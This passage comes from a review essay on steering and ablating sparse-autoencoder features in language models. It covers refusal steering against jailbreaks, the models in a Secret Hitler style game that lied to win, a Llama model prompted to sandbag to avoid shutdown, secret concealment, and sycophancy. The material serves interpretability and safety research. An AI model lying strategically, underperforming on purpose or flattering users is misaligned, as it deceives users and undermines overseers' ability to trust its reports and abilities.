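Auto Steer changed the style more than the prompt did, but it also made the model much less accurate. When it steered the 8B model to be "educational and accessible", accuracy fell to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Asking for the same styles in the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the styles themselves can't explain the loss. Some of the loss may come from formatting, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the required answer tag. They also tested only the tool's default strength. The result shows that this default is outside the usable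 range for many of these styles, but not whether a lower setting would have worked.

### A refusal feature and a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini

The Claude experiment covered social bias and political opinion. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They then asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and took as candidates 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each candidate to 12 on 250 test prompts and chose the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

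They later repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its own SAE. The table gives results for one refusal feature in each model. The refusal rates are for Wild Guard, a test set with both safe and unsafe prompts. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

| Model and clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, none | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
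| Phi-3 Mini, 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 60% | 3% | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.5 | 73% | 7% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2.5 | 80% | 12% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 | 82% | 16% | 53% | 7% |

As expected, a model with an amplified refusal feature also refuses harmless requests, but its loss of accuracy is harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals among Phi-3's benchmark answers, and scores fell in mathematics as well as in subjects that touch on violence or crime. The steered model chose option C on MMLU far more often than the other options, which suggests that its answers depended less on the questions. The SAE's reconstruction error does not explain the loss either. The researchers kept the error term when they steered, and the model scored 66 percent on MMLU and 86 percent on GSM8K in a separate run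 on the unedited reconstruction.

To test whether the problem was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini produce text about Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, on some benchmarks by more than it had with the refusal feature. The outputs included a claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and remarks on Kant in reply to a question about canceling a phone contract. The researchers conclude that feature steering in general causes the damage, rather than a conflict between safety and ability.

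This is plausible and consistent with the limit shared by 29 different features in Claude, but the evidence is weak. One comparison feature is not enough to show what an average feature would do, and the researchers found that feature among those active in the same Molotov refusal. A stronger control would have steered many random features with edits of equal size.

The usable range also depends on which ability is measured. In the Llama rows, raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points and removed almost all of its ability to solve math problems. Durmus and colleagues tested Claude on MMLU and PubMedQA, which don't require long chains of calculation. Claude's math ability may therefore have started to decline within the range that looked safe.

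In another test, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the Phi-3 refusal feature's value instead of clamping it. They expected this to be gentler, because multiplication has no effect where the value is zero. A factor of 100 hardly changed MMLU accuracy, but a factor of 250 reduced it to 44 percent and a factor of 500 to 2 percent. The feature must therefore have a small but nonzero value on ordinary exam questions, even though these call for no refusal. This value seems to matter little at its normal size.

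Whether a feature has a usable range also depends on how much steering the behavior needs. The same feature can be a practical defense against one kind of jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's refusals) but damage the model too much when used against another. O'Brien and colleagues tested steering against several kinds, and two needed very different strengths. One appends a computer-generated string to a harmful request. Clamping two refusal features to 4 cut its success rate from 54 to 13 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell only 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. The other uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works. Clamping one refusal feature to 6 reduced its average success rate only from 91 to 82 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent required a clamp of 12, which also cut the model's MMLU accuracy by about half.

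### Ways to reduce the damage

Several methods have since reduced the side effects of steering. The simplest is to steer less often. O'Brien and colleagues put a classifier in front of Phi-3 Mini and clamped the refusal feature to 12 only when the classifier judged a prompt unsafe. The model then refused 86 percent of unsafe prompts and 9 percent of safe ones, and scored 66 percent on MMLU and 85 percent on GSM8K. Steering selectively removed nearly all the damage. But the defense now depends on the classifier, which misses some unsafe prompts and which an attacker might also fool.

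Activation capping is similarly selective, but it works token by token. Let p = x·v be the amount of activity along a direction v of length 1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the formula for a cap at a threshold τ:

x′ = x − max(0, p − τ)·v

If p is 1, 2 and 6 on three tokens, steering by −4 changes these values to −3, −2 and 2, while a cap at τ = 2 changes them to 1, 2 and 2. Both lower the highest value to 2, but the cap leaves the other two unchanged and never pushes activity below the threshold. In this respect a cap is closer to removal than negative steering is, but it does not test whether the model needs the direction, because activity up to τ remains.

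A floor instead raises values that are too low. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies floors to Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, along a direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona, to resist jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The experiments track harmful answers and performance on four ability benchmarks. Limiting activity along a second, very similar direction, computed from the differences between many role-played characters, reduced both models' abilities more, particularly Qwen's. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text in Qwen 3 32B do not carry over to other languages.

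Neither of these capping methods uses SAE features. Most of the progress with SAE features has come from choosing them better. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features whose activation correlates with correct answers on a task. On MMLU, one version changed 879 of Gemma 2 2B's answers, correcting 697 and making 182 wrong. Fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights, reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, and the share it made wrong was about twice as large. Steering can therefore raise exam scores when the exam is the target, but that is easier than changing a model's opinions or manners without affecting its exam scores. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the same version made about as many answers wrong as it corrected.

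*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* predicts some side effects before steering, using measurements such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features. The experiments test 300 features in each of four models to see whether those with the best predicted scores also behave better on new text. In GPT-2 Small, these features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B they disturbed fewer features but were not more consistent, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was partial. The tests used weak steering on encyclopedia text, so it is uncertain whether the chosen features would also do less harm to exam scores at the strengths needed to change a behavior.

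Researchers still choose the steering strength mostly by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) mathematically analyzes a simplified model, which has a maximum strength before its output degenerates. Beyond that strength, the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, or its output no longer depends on the prompt. Phi-3's preference for option C looks like an early stage of this. The analysis covers directions computed from contrasting examples and leaves SAE features for future work.

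*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) takes a more practical approach by setting a limit on acceptable damage. Raj tested seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, again using directions from contrasting examples. For each behavior, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed it most while keeping the estimated loss on each of three ability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. Raj treated raising and lowering a behavior as separate cases, then tested the chosen settings on new questions without further changes.

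With a budget of 1 point, only 37.5 percent of the settings changed the behavior and stayed within the budget, compared with 72.7 percent for 3 points and 76.8 percent for 5. Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to chance, because 1 point on a test of 1,500 questions is only 15 answers. Even so, a range that looks safe on the questions used to find it is probably somewhat too wide, and Durmus and colleagues did not check theirs on a second set of questions. Random directions of the same length changed the behaviors much less than the chosen directions, so the effects were not just due to disturbing the model. Settings that passed on all three benchmarks could still harm abilities that the budget did not cover.

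## Strategic lying in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2: turning down the deception features

In the Claude experiments, researchers never turned down a deception feature while the model was lying. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Secret Agenda* (2025). They tuned more than 100 features, many with deception-related labels, and the model kept lying. They suspect that the labels are wrong, or that strategic lying is spread over computations that single features don't capture. How strongly the experiment supports these explanations depends on whether the features were active during the lies and, if they weren't, on what the tuning did to them.

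### A game that rewards lying

The researchers based their game on Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. The model receives a prewritten transcript of five rounds with four other players and takes over in the sixth. It is secretly the Fascist Leader, and it wins as soon as the others elect it president but loses if ten rounds pass first. Three players have just nominated it, and two opponents demand to know its party. One warns that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and an incoming president can pardon a liar.

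Lies are easy to count because any model that claims to be a Liberal has lied. All 38 models tested lied at least once, but this result is limited because the researchers ran some models only twice and none more than 30 times, and Grok 3 lied in just 2 of 10 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models that lied in 90 to 100 percent of runs, so there was plenty of lying for an intervention to stop.

All six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once, so the political theme was not the cause. In some models, the written reasoning shows deliberate lying. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it could lie because the system had no way to check.

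### Inactive features in Gemma 2

The researchers first looked at which features were active during the lies. They gave Gemma 2 a shortened version of the game and used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, they searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation".

Most of the features the researchers found were inactive during most of the lies, including those labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". Only feature 5665, whose label is about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The results were similar on transcripts from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information. Because GPT-4 wrote those lies, the transcripts show how Gemma's features respond when it reads lies, but not which features are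 active when Gemma itself lies.

The paper gives no activation values and no count of the lies examined. An appendix lists two of the supposedly inactive features among those that were "consistently flagged", but does not specify whether they were flagged by the keyword search or because they were active.

If the features were inactive, the model would have told the same lies with them ablated. In that case, we can conclude without an experiment that the model didn't need those features for those lies.

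This conclusion covers only the features that the search found in the SAE that the researchers used. Even when a feature's activation is zero, the model's activity can still contain something along that feature's direction, because Gemma Scope's SAEs output zero unless a feature's signal passes a learned threshold. A weaker signal ends up in other features or in the reconstruction error.

The secrecy feature was active, which made it the obvious candidate for ablation, but the paper doesn't report removing it. The feature may also have been responding to the prompt, which is full of hidden roles and suspicion. Giving the model the same transcript with an honest role would have helped to check this. An honest player would also say "I am a Liberal", so if the feature were equally active in both cases, it would be responding to the game rather than the lie.

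### Tuning more than 100 features in Llama

To adjust the model's features, the researchers switched to Llama 3.3 70B and a Goodfire dashboard. They used the snails and slugs version, in which the model is secretly the leader of the slugs. They searched for features related to deception, lying, scheming, hidden agendas, reporting and identity, picked some by hand, and set them to −1 and +1, the ends of the dashboard's scale.

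None of the features that came up in the search for deception stopped the model from lying when turned down to −1. The model still claimed to be a snail, although the wording of the lie sometimes changed. For comparison, the researchers turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

An appendix adds some exceptions. It files several of them under Gemma, although the paper describes tuning only in Llama.

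| Feature | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" | −1 or +1 | the model lies |
| "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" | −1 | the model lies openly |
| "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" | +1 | incoherent text |
| Three features together | maximum suppression | occasionally no lie, but badly degraded text |
| "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" | maximum | guilty confessions that read like public apologies |
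| "People falling for deception or trickery" | maximum | the model lies on prompts where it was otherwise honest |
| Identity features | not specified | often repetition, such as "I am" and "Who is" |

One feature was therefore enough for the model to lie on some prompts, and its label describes the victims of deception. The feature that produced confessions has a label about grammar. Both results are reasons to distrust searching for features by label. The confessions also show that steering could change the model's answer in this game.

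### What a setting of −1 does to an inactive feature

DeLeeuw and colleagues write that −1 suppresses a feature completely, which makes it sound like removal. Goodfire's documentation suggests that it goes further.

In September 2024, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* described an earlier version of the tool, for Llama 3 8B. Its scale ran from a feature's highest observed activation, which we can call h, down to −h. The tool kept the reconstruction error in place. An older version of Goodfire's code has two modes. The default, "nudge", adds the chosen value to the feature's current activation f, while "pin" replaces f with the chosen value. If −1 means −h, then, in the notation used earlier:

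nudge: x′ = x − h·d

pin: x′ = x − (h + f)·d

When the feature is inactive, f is zero and both formulas give x − h·d, so a setting of −1 still subtracts the feature's direction. The code has no special setting for ablation, since pinning a feature to "False" sets its value to −0.3.

The size of this push in the 70B model is less clear. Goodfire's reference page for the later tool gives a typical range of −1 to 1 but doesn't define the unit. An example in the company's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* suggests that a setting of 1 is strong. The model describes the Andromeda Galaxy while a feature for pirate speech is turned up. The style changes completely at about 0.5. Most of the facts are still right at 0.6, but many are wrong at 1.

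The Llama experiment therefore intervened on the model even when the features were inactive. It tested whether pushing the model away from a "deception" direction would make it honest, rather than whether the features were necessary for lying. For these features, the push did not make the model honest.

For active features, the result is indirect evidence about removal, because a nudge of −1 subtracts h, which is normally more than removal would subtract. If the effect grows steadily with the size of the nudge, a model that still lies after the larger subtraction would also have lied after removal. Steering effects aren't always so regular, as the tennis feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed.

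Most of the features were probably inactive at most tokens. Goodfire reports that about 121 of its SAE's features are active on an average token, out of a total that DeLeeuw and colleagues put at about 65,000. A transcript about hidden slugs should activate more deception features than ordinary text, but the paper gives no figures for Llama either.

### How much the failure shows

The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers ran the game at each setting, which limits conclusions about single features more than conclusions about the group. If turning down a feature gave the model a 30 percent chance of answering honestly, three runs would still all produce lies about a third of the time. But if 100 features had one run each and none produced an honest answer, the average chance of honesty was probably below 3 percent. The experiment is decent evidence that turning down a feature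 with a deception label seldom stops this lie, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect from some of these features.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers mostly tuned one feature at a time. Goodfire had reported a year earlier that turning up one feature was normally enough to produce a behavior, while preventing a behavior often required setting several features to negative values. It attributed this partly to SAEs often containing several features that respond to similar inputs. The results for three features together may be an instance of this. But the text was also badly degraded, so any drop in lying may only reflect the model's inability to play the game. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them also disrupts play.

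The search may also have missed relevant features. Goodfire removed about 3.5 percent of the features from its 70B SAE before release because they were harmful or never active. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* lists malicious behaviors among what the company filtered out, so the removed features could have included some for deceiving people.

The banana feature shows that the dashboard worked, but it is an easy comparison. Bananas are a topic with an obvious word, whereas whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's hidden role. For example, "I am a Snail" is true when three of the players say it and false when the model does. A better comparison would have used another behavior that depends on context, along with unrelated features at the same strength.

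It's also debatable whether this is deception in the relevant sense. The model is prompted to play ruthlessly to win, and bluffing is the point of such games. It may be writing lines for a character, as a novelist writes dialogue for a liar. If so, deception features might have little to do with these lies but still matter when a model misleads its own user. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that the prompt's instruction prevents them from drawing conclusions about spontaneous deception.

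### Several deception features at once, and TruthfulQA

A month later, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, suppressed deception features in the same model and appeared to get the opposite result. They mainly studied what models say about their own consciousness, where nobody knows which answer is honest. But they also tested the features on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

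The researchers steered two to four features together, drawn at random from a group related to deception and roleplay. One was "Tactical deception and misdirection methods"; steering it had failed to stop the lie in the game. The model's average truthfulness was 0.44 when the features were suppressed (settings between −0.6 and −0.4) and 0.20 when they were amplified (+0.4 to +0.6). Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories that they could compare.

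The difference is large and consistent, but the comparison is between two steered models, with no unsteered baseline. If the unsteered model would also have scored 0.44, suppression had no effect and the whole difference came from amplification. This is a real possibility, because steering more strongly with the pirate feature also made the model less factually accurate. The comparison also doesn't include unrelated features steered at the same strengths. Berg and colleagues did find that the same steering had little effect on how the model handled violent, sexual and political prompts, which is some evidence that the features don't alter everything the model was trained to do.

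Even a clear gain on TruthfulQA would not show that the model lied less, because a model can repeat a myth that it has learned. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) point out in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that such benchmarks often do not distinguish a lack of knowledge from deception. In the game, however, the prompt states the model's role, so ignorance is unlikely to explain a false claim about it.

The two results are compatible. Deception features may influence how readily Llama repeats falsehoods without determining whether it lies to win a game. Steering several features together may also produce effects that steering a single feature can't.

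### A Llama told to underperform

Another experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, in *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, tests whether steering can undo sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities. The prompt told the model that it would be shut down as dangerous if it seemed too competent, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. With this prompt, the model's accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security fell from 58.6 percent to 15.6 percent.

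The researchers chose 15 features by hand: five related to sandbagging, deception or testing; five to expertise or accuracy; and five unrelated to either. They steered each feature at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and measured how much of the 43-point loss this recovered. They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was in real use and need not fear a shutdown. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the recovery rates.

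| Intervention | Share of loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Told to underperform, no steering | 0% | 15.6% |
| "Random selection probability word problems", −1 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", −1 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Japanese emoticons, +0.5 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Added sentence, no steering | 83.3% | 51.4% |
| Normal prompt | 100% | 58.6% |

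The feature whose label describes sandbagging came second, behind a feature from the unrelated group. The researchers judged the relevant features slightly better overall, called the results mixed, and warned that steering might just be adding noise.

The accuracies make that warning more serious. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. To score only 15.6 percent, the model presumably had to recognize many right answers and avoid them. Any intervention that merely left the model guessing would therefore count as recovering about 22 percent of the loss. The three best features brought accuracy to between 25 and 27 percent, which on 1,000 questions is hard to distinguish from guessing. Steering may have stopped the model from avoiding right answers but left it guessing, whereas the added sentence did recover real ability.

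The feature for misrepresenting ability matches the behavior almost perfectly, yet turning it down worked no better than turning down a feature for probability problems. As in the game, though, steering at −1 pushed the feature down without ablating it, the researchers steered one feature at a time, and the model was following instructions to deceive.

No replication of any of these three Llama experiments appears to have been published. In February 2026, Goodfire retired the interface the experiments relied on, but the SAE was released separately as a download, so other researchers can still run the missing test. They would find the features that are active during a lie and set them to exactly zero, first one at a time and then in groups.

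### Choosing features without their labels

If labels are a poor guide, researchers can look for features whose activity differs between honest and dishonest responses. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this using 149 prompts meant to induce a 70B Llama model to trade on inside information. They compared average feature activations in responses where the model made the trade and responses where it refused, and the two groups formed visibly separate clusters. They found the same separation with an SAE for an 8B Llama model.

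This was a correlation, as the researchers didn't intervene on the features. The features that differed most in the 8B SAE have labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". A response that places an order contains a quantity and a transaction, so these features may just reflect what the model was writing. The comparison was also between trading and refusing, rather than between lying and telling the truth. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports a similar separation in a version of Llama 3.3 70B with additional training, and also describes its results as correlations because it includes no steering or ablation.

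Features found in this way may also work for only one kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, and tested them on several kinds of deception. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. One simple detector scored 0.84 when the model pretended to be something it was not, such as a human, but 0.13 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge, meaning it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. Detectors given examples of each kind of lie scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at the same layer. The model's activity therefore carries information about each kind of lie, but apparently not in one common form, so removing the features behind one kind might leave the others intact.

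Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, selected features by their effects and got a much stronger result. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Each of their 100 prompts gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They traced which features connected words such as "hidden" to the answer, and kept 112 that could be steered to switch the model between concealing the word and revealing it.

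Turning a feature down meant subtracting five times its own activation, so a feature with an activation of 2 went to −8, while an inactive feature stayed at 0. Unlike the Goodfire setting, this changes only active features, but it still pushes them well past removal, which would stop at 0. Suppressing the ten most frequent features made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had concealed it. Suppressing just two of them, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the same result. Other pairs from the top ten succeeded 45.8 percent of the time on average.

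This is good evidence that a few well-chosen features can control a behavior, at least in a small model and on one type of prompt, but weaker evidence that the model needs them to conceal something. Lim and colleagues tried only one strength, and all their comparison features came from the same list of 112. Turning the ten features up, which should have increased concealment, also made the model reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had been hiding it. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model.

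Keeping a secret on request is also different from choosing to lie. The two features may represent the instruction to hide the word, in which case suppressing them would make the model ignore it and answer as it normally does. Researchers could check this by setting both features to exactly zero and seeing whether the model still follows other instructions in the same prompt.

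## Sycophancy in Llama 3 8B: one behavior, several ways of removing it

Turning down deception features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it from lying. Either the features don't affect lying, or the researchers turned them down in the wrong way. Trying a second method on the same behavior can help show which. Researchers have compared two methods on sycophancy in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much smaller model. Subtracting what the chosen features add to the model's activations had far less effect than removing what those features detect.

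### What a feature detects and what it adds

For each feature, an SAE learns an encoder vector w, which determines what turns the feature on, and a separate decoder vector d, which is the direction the feature adds. The two vectors can point in different directions.

The usual removal method uses the decoder. It is often called masked reconstruction, and for a chosen set of features it subtracts each one's contribution:

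x′ = x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ)

Despite the name, this version keeps the reconstruction error, so it amounts to zero ablation of several features at once.

The alternative, S&P Top-K (short for "selection and projection"), dates from September 2025 and uses the encoder:

1. Rank the SAE's features by how closely they track the behavior, and keep the top k.
2. Combine their encoder vectors into one axis, u = a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ. The weights a come from a linear classifier that learns to separate examples with the behavior from examples without it, and some of them are negative. This step is optional.
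3. Rescale u to length 1 and remove everything along it: x′ = x − (x·u)·u.

The SAE is no longer needed after the second step, and the projection acts directly on the model's own activity. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, S&P Top-K substantially reduced both sycophancy and aggressiveness, with gains up to 3.6 times those of masked reconstruction.

The equations suggest one reason for the gap. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, so that w·x + β = 2, and suppose w·d = 0.6. Masked reconstruction subtracts the feature's whole contribution, 2d. Running the encoder again on the edited activity gives 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the feature is still active at 40 percent of its original strength. In general, an activation of f falls only to f(1 − w·d) when w·d is between 0 and 1. Llama contains no SAE, so this leftover activation does nothing directly, but it means the pattern the encoder detects is still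 partly there, and later layers may be able to use it.

Projecting out w instead makes w·x′ exactly zero. This leaves only β, so the feature is off if β is zero or negative. The guarantee is weaker for a combined axis, because the projection removes only one weighted sum and individual features may stay on. How much of the gap in Llama this explains depends on how closely the two vectors are aligned for these features.

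A weak result from masked reconstruction therefore shows that the model can be sycophantic without those features' contributions, but not that it can be sycophantic without the information they detect. S&P Top-K uses projection, which also removes what other features and the reconstruction error contribute along the axis, even on tokens where every chosen feature is off. Its success is therefore good evidence that something along the axis matters for sycophancy, but much weaker evidence that the model needs the features used to define the axis.

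### What the two methods cost

S&P Top-K was also tested on image search, in a comparison that included more variants. The aim was to remove gender from a model's representation of celebrity photographs, so that searches would return a more balanced mix of men and women. The table shows the remaining gender imbalance in the top 500 results and a score for recognizing hair color, which the edit should not affect. A hair-color score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. In every row but the first, a ranking method called Stylist chose 16 features.

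| Removal method | Gender imbalance (lower is better) | Hair-color score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection, separate decoder vectors | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection, separate encoder vectors | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projection, combined decoder axis | 0.099 | 0.752 |
| Projection, combined encoder axis | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Masked reconstruction nearly halved the imbalance but left the model close to guessing on hair color. Projecting out the separate encoder vectors removed more of the imbalance and did less damage. Projecting out the combined axis did almost no damage but reduced the imbalance less than half as much as projecting out the separate vectors.

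According to the developers, no feature represents "male" alone. The features are closer to "human and male" or "human and female", so removing them also removes information about people in general, including their hair. The classifier gives one group of features positive weights and the other negative weights, so the shared "human" part largely cancels.

The choice of features also mattered. When a linear classifier, rather than Stylist, chose the 16 features, masked reconstruction more than doubled the imbalance, to 0.260. Someone who tried only that combination might have concluded that the SAE had no useful gender features. The comparison covers three ways of choosing features but has no random-feature control, so it shows which ways work better but not how well 16 random features would have done.

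Gender in photographs is a simpler target than sycophancy in conversation, and the side effects in Llama may be different. The 3.6 figure is also a ratio of improvements. If masked reconstruction had lowered a sycophancy score by 5 points, for example, a reduction 3.6 times as large would be 18 points, which could still leave plenty of sycophancy.

There is a little evidence that ablating sycophancy damages a language model's other abilities. A forum post, *llm sycophancy control with dynamic inhibitory regulation*, reports that ablating a sycophancy subspace (a set of related directions) in GPT-2 and Gemma 2B lowered MMLU performance by 10 percent, and in one case reduced the output to repetitions of the word "Mirage". The post attributes the damage to overlap between SAE features and directions that the model needs for other purposes, and proposes a feedback loop that adjusts the intervention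 as the model runs. This evidence is weak, partly because GPT-2 does little better than guessing on MMLU even before ablation.

### A feature for having someone to talk to

The features in these experiments track sycophancy itself. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of it. A base model has learned only to continue text, and its output is not addressed to anyone. Further training turns it into an assistant that replies to a user and tries to satisfy them. Sun and colleagues suspected that the model's signals for having an addressee, which they call addressivity, also make it sycophantic.

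They chose features without using labels. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same content that differed in a single cue: the model's own chat format or a foreign one, an instruction to reply or to continue the text, or an opinion in the first person or the third. For each cue, they averaged every feature's activation over the model's responses, then picked the feature most elevated when the cue was present and the one most elevated when it was absent. They did this in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

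Next, the researchers steered with these features at strengths that lowered MMLU scores by no more than 5 percent. The instruction cue had the largest effects. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned models when the researchers added the direction of the feature associated with merely continuing a text. The middle three rows use posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

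| Measure | Gemma 2 9B, before and after | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 75% → 74% | 72% → 67% |
| Validates the user's feelings (score) | 0.50 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| Avoids clear advice (score) | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.64 |
| Accepts the user's framing (score) | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.22 |
| Turns of debate before it first changes sides | 3.2 → 3.8 | 2.8 → 3.5 |

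Warmth toward the user fell much more than willingness to abandon a correct answer. Across all cues and measures, counting steering in both directions, 58 of 60 comparisons in Gemma and 54 of 60 in Llama were statistically significant in the expected direction. In the base models, only 4 of 64 were. Sun and colleagues found no such effect when they steered random features at the same layer and strength. They also found no meaningful loss of conversational quality or instruction-following.

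This is some of the better evidence that steering can reduce sycophancy with tolerable side effects. But the researchers amplified the feature associated with having no addressee, and did not lower the one associated with having an addressee. The experiment therefore shows that amplifying the first feature is enough to reduce sycophancy, but not whether the second is necessary for sycophancy.

In another experiment, they did remove an addressivity feature and measured the effect on a separate SAE feature for sycophancy. They used the base model's addressivity feature for both versions of each model.

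| Model | Change in sycophancy feature, forum posts | Change in sycophancy feature, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −9% | +197% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −74% | +11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −64% | +6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −100% | −98% |

In the instruction-tuned Llama, removing one feature almost completely switched off the sycophancy feature. In Gemma, the effect depended on the questions, and the sycophancy feature became more active on exam questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the link between addressivity and sycophancy, and most of the numbers are consistent with this.

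However, these are changes in a feature's activation, and the accompanying behavioral results come from amplifying addressivity. The obvious next experiment is to remove the addressivity feature from the instruction-tuned Llama and count how often the model still sides with the user. If it did so as often as before, the sycophancy feature would be a poor indicator of sycophancy.

The removal may also have been broader than "setting a feature to zero" suggests. Sun and colleagues refer back to an earlier test of whether the model can identify who is being spoken to. In that test, they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the feature's direction, which is equivalent to projecting out that direction throughout the model. For this result, they compare base and instruction-tuned models. A random-feature control would be useful here too, since some features may switch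 off after almost any disturbance of that size.

A training experiment by Sun and colleagues supports the broader idea. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemma 2 9B on conversations with a user called "John", and its score for validating feelings on the forum posts rose from 0.04 to 0.45. After a further round of training, the model was about as sycophantic toward five other names as toward John, so it had apparently learned to please whoever it was talking to.

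### Finding the features without removing them

If sycophancy and refusal shared features, removing those features to stop sycophancy might also make a model answer dangerous requests. The LessWrong post *refusal and sycophancy under llamascope* looks for shared features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. The sycophancy prompts are exam questions that the model normally gets right, with an added sentence claiming that three other AIs agreed on a wrong answer. For refusal, the post compares harmful requests with harmless ones.

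At each layer from 7 to 25, the author subtracted the model's average activity on one kind of prompt from its average on the other, and kept the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the difference. The author then estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients, which average the slope as the feature moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other, and multiply that average by the change in value. The attribution method used on Claude takes the slope at a single point, so integrated gradients should be more accurate where the slope changes.

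The strongest refusal feature was at layer 11 and the strongest sycophancy feature at layer 18. The two behaviors shared none of their top 20 features at any layer the post lists. This argues against heavy sharing, but not very strongly. No refusal feature in the post's table passed the threshold from layer 15 on, so no overlap was possible there. One set of prompts is also about crime and the other about exam questions, and different subjects activate different features whatever the behavior. Features at different layers can also depend on one another.

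The post's top sycophancy feature is also a doubtful candidate for removal. Just before the model answers, the feature's activation averaged 1.02 with the false claim in the prompt and 0.096 without it, so it responds to the pressure. But it is also active on mathematical and logical notation. Removing it could make the model worse at the exam questions used in the test, which would leave fewer correct answers for the model to abandon under pressure. The author removed no features and reports no random-feature control. The post presents the work as preparation for a test of whether suppressing sycophancy affects refusal.

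### Retraining neurons instead of deleting them

The features in the post and in Sun and colleagues' experiments come from the residual stream, which may not be the best place to intervene. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to detect when a model swaps a correct answer for an incorrect one to please the user. The probes worked on the residual stream, the attention heads (which move information between tokens) and the MLPs (which process each token separately), but steering with them worked best in a small number of attention heads in the middle layers. A researcher who steered only the residual stream might therefore see a weak effect because of the location and wrongly attribute it to the direction.

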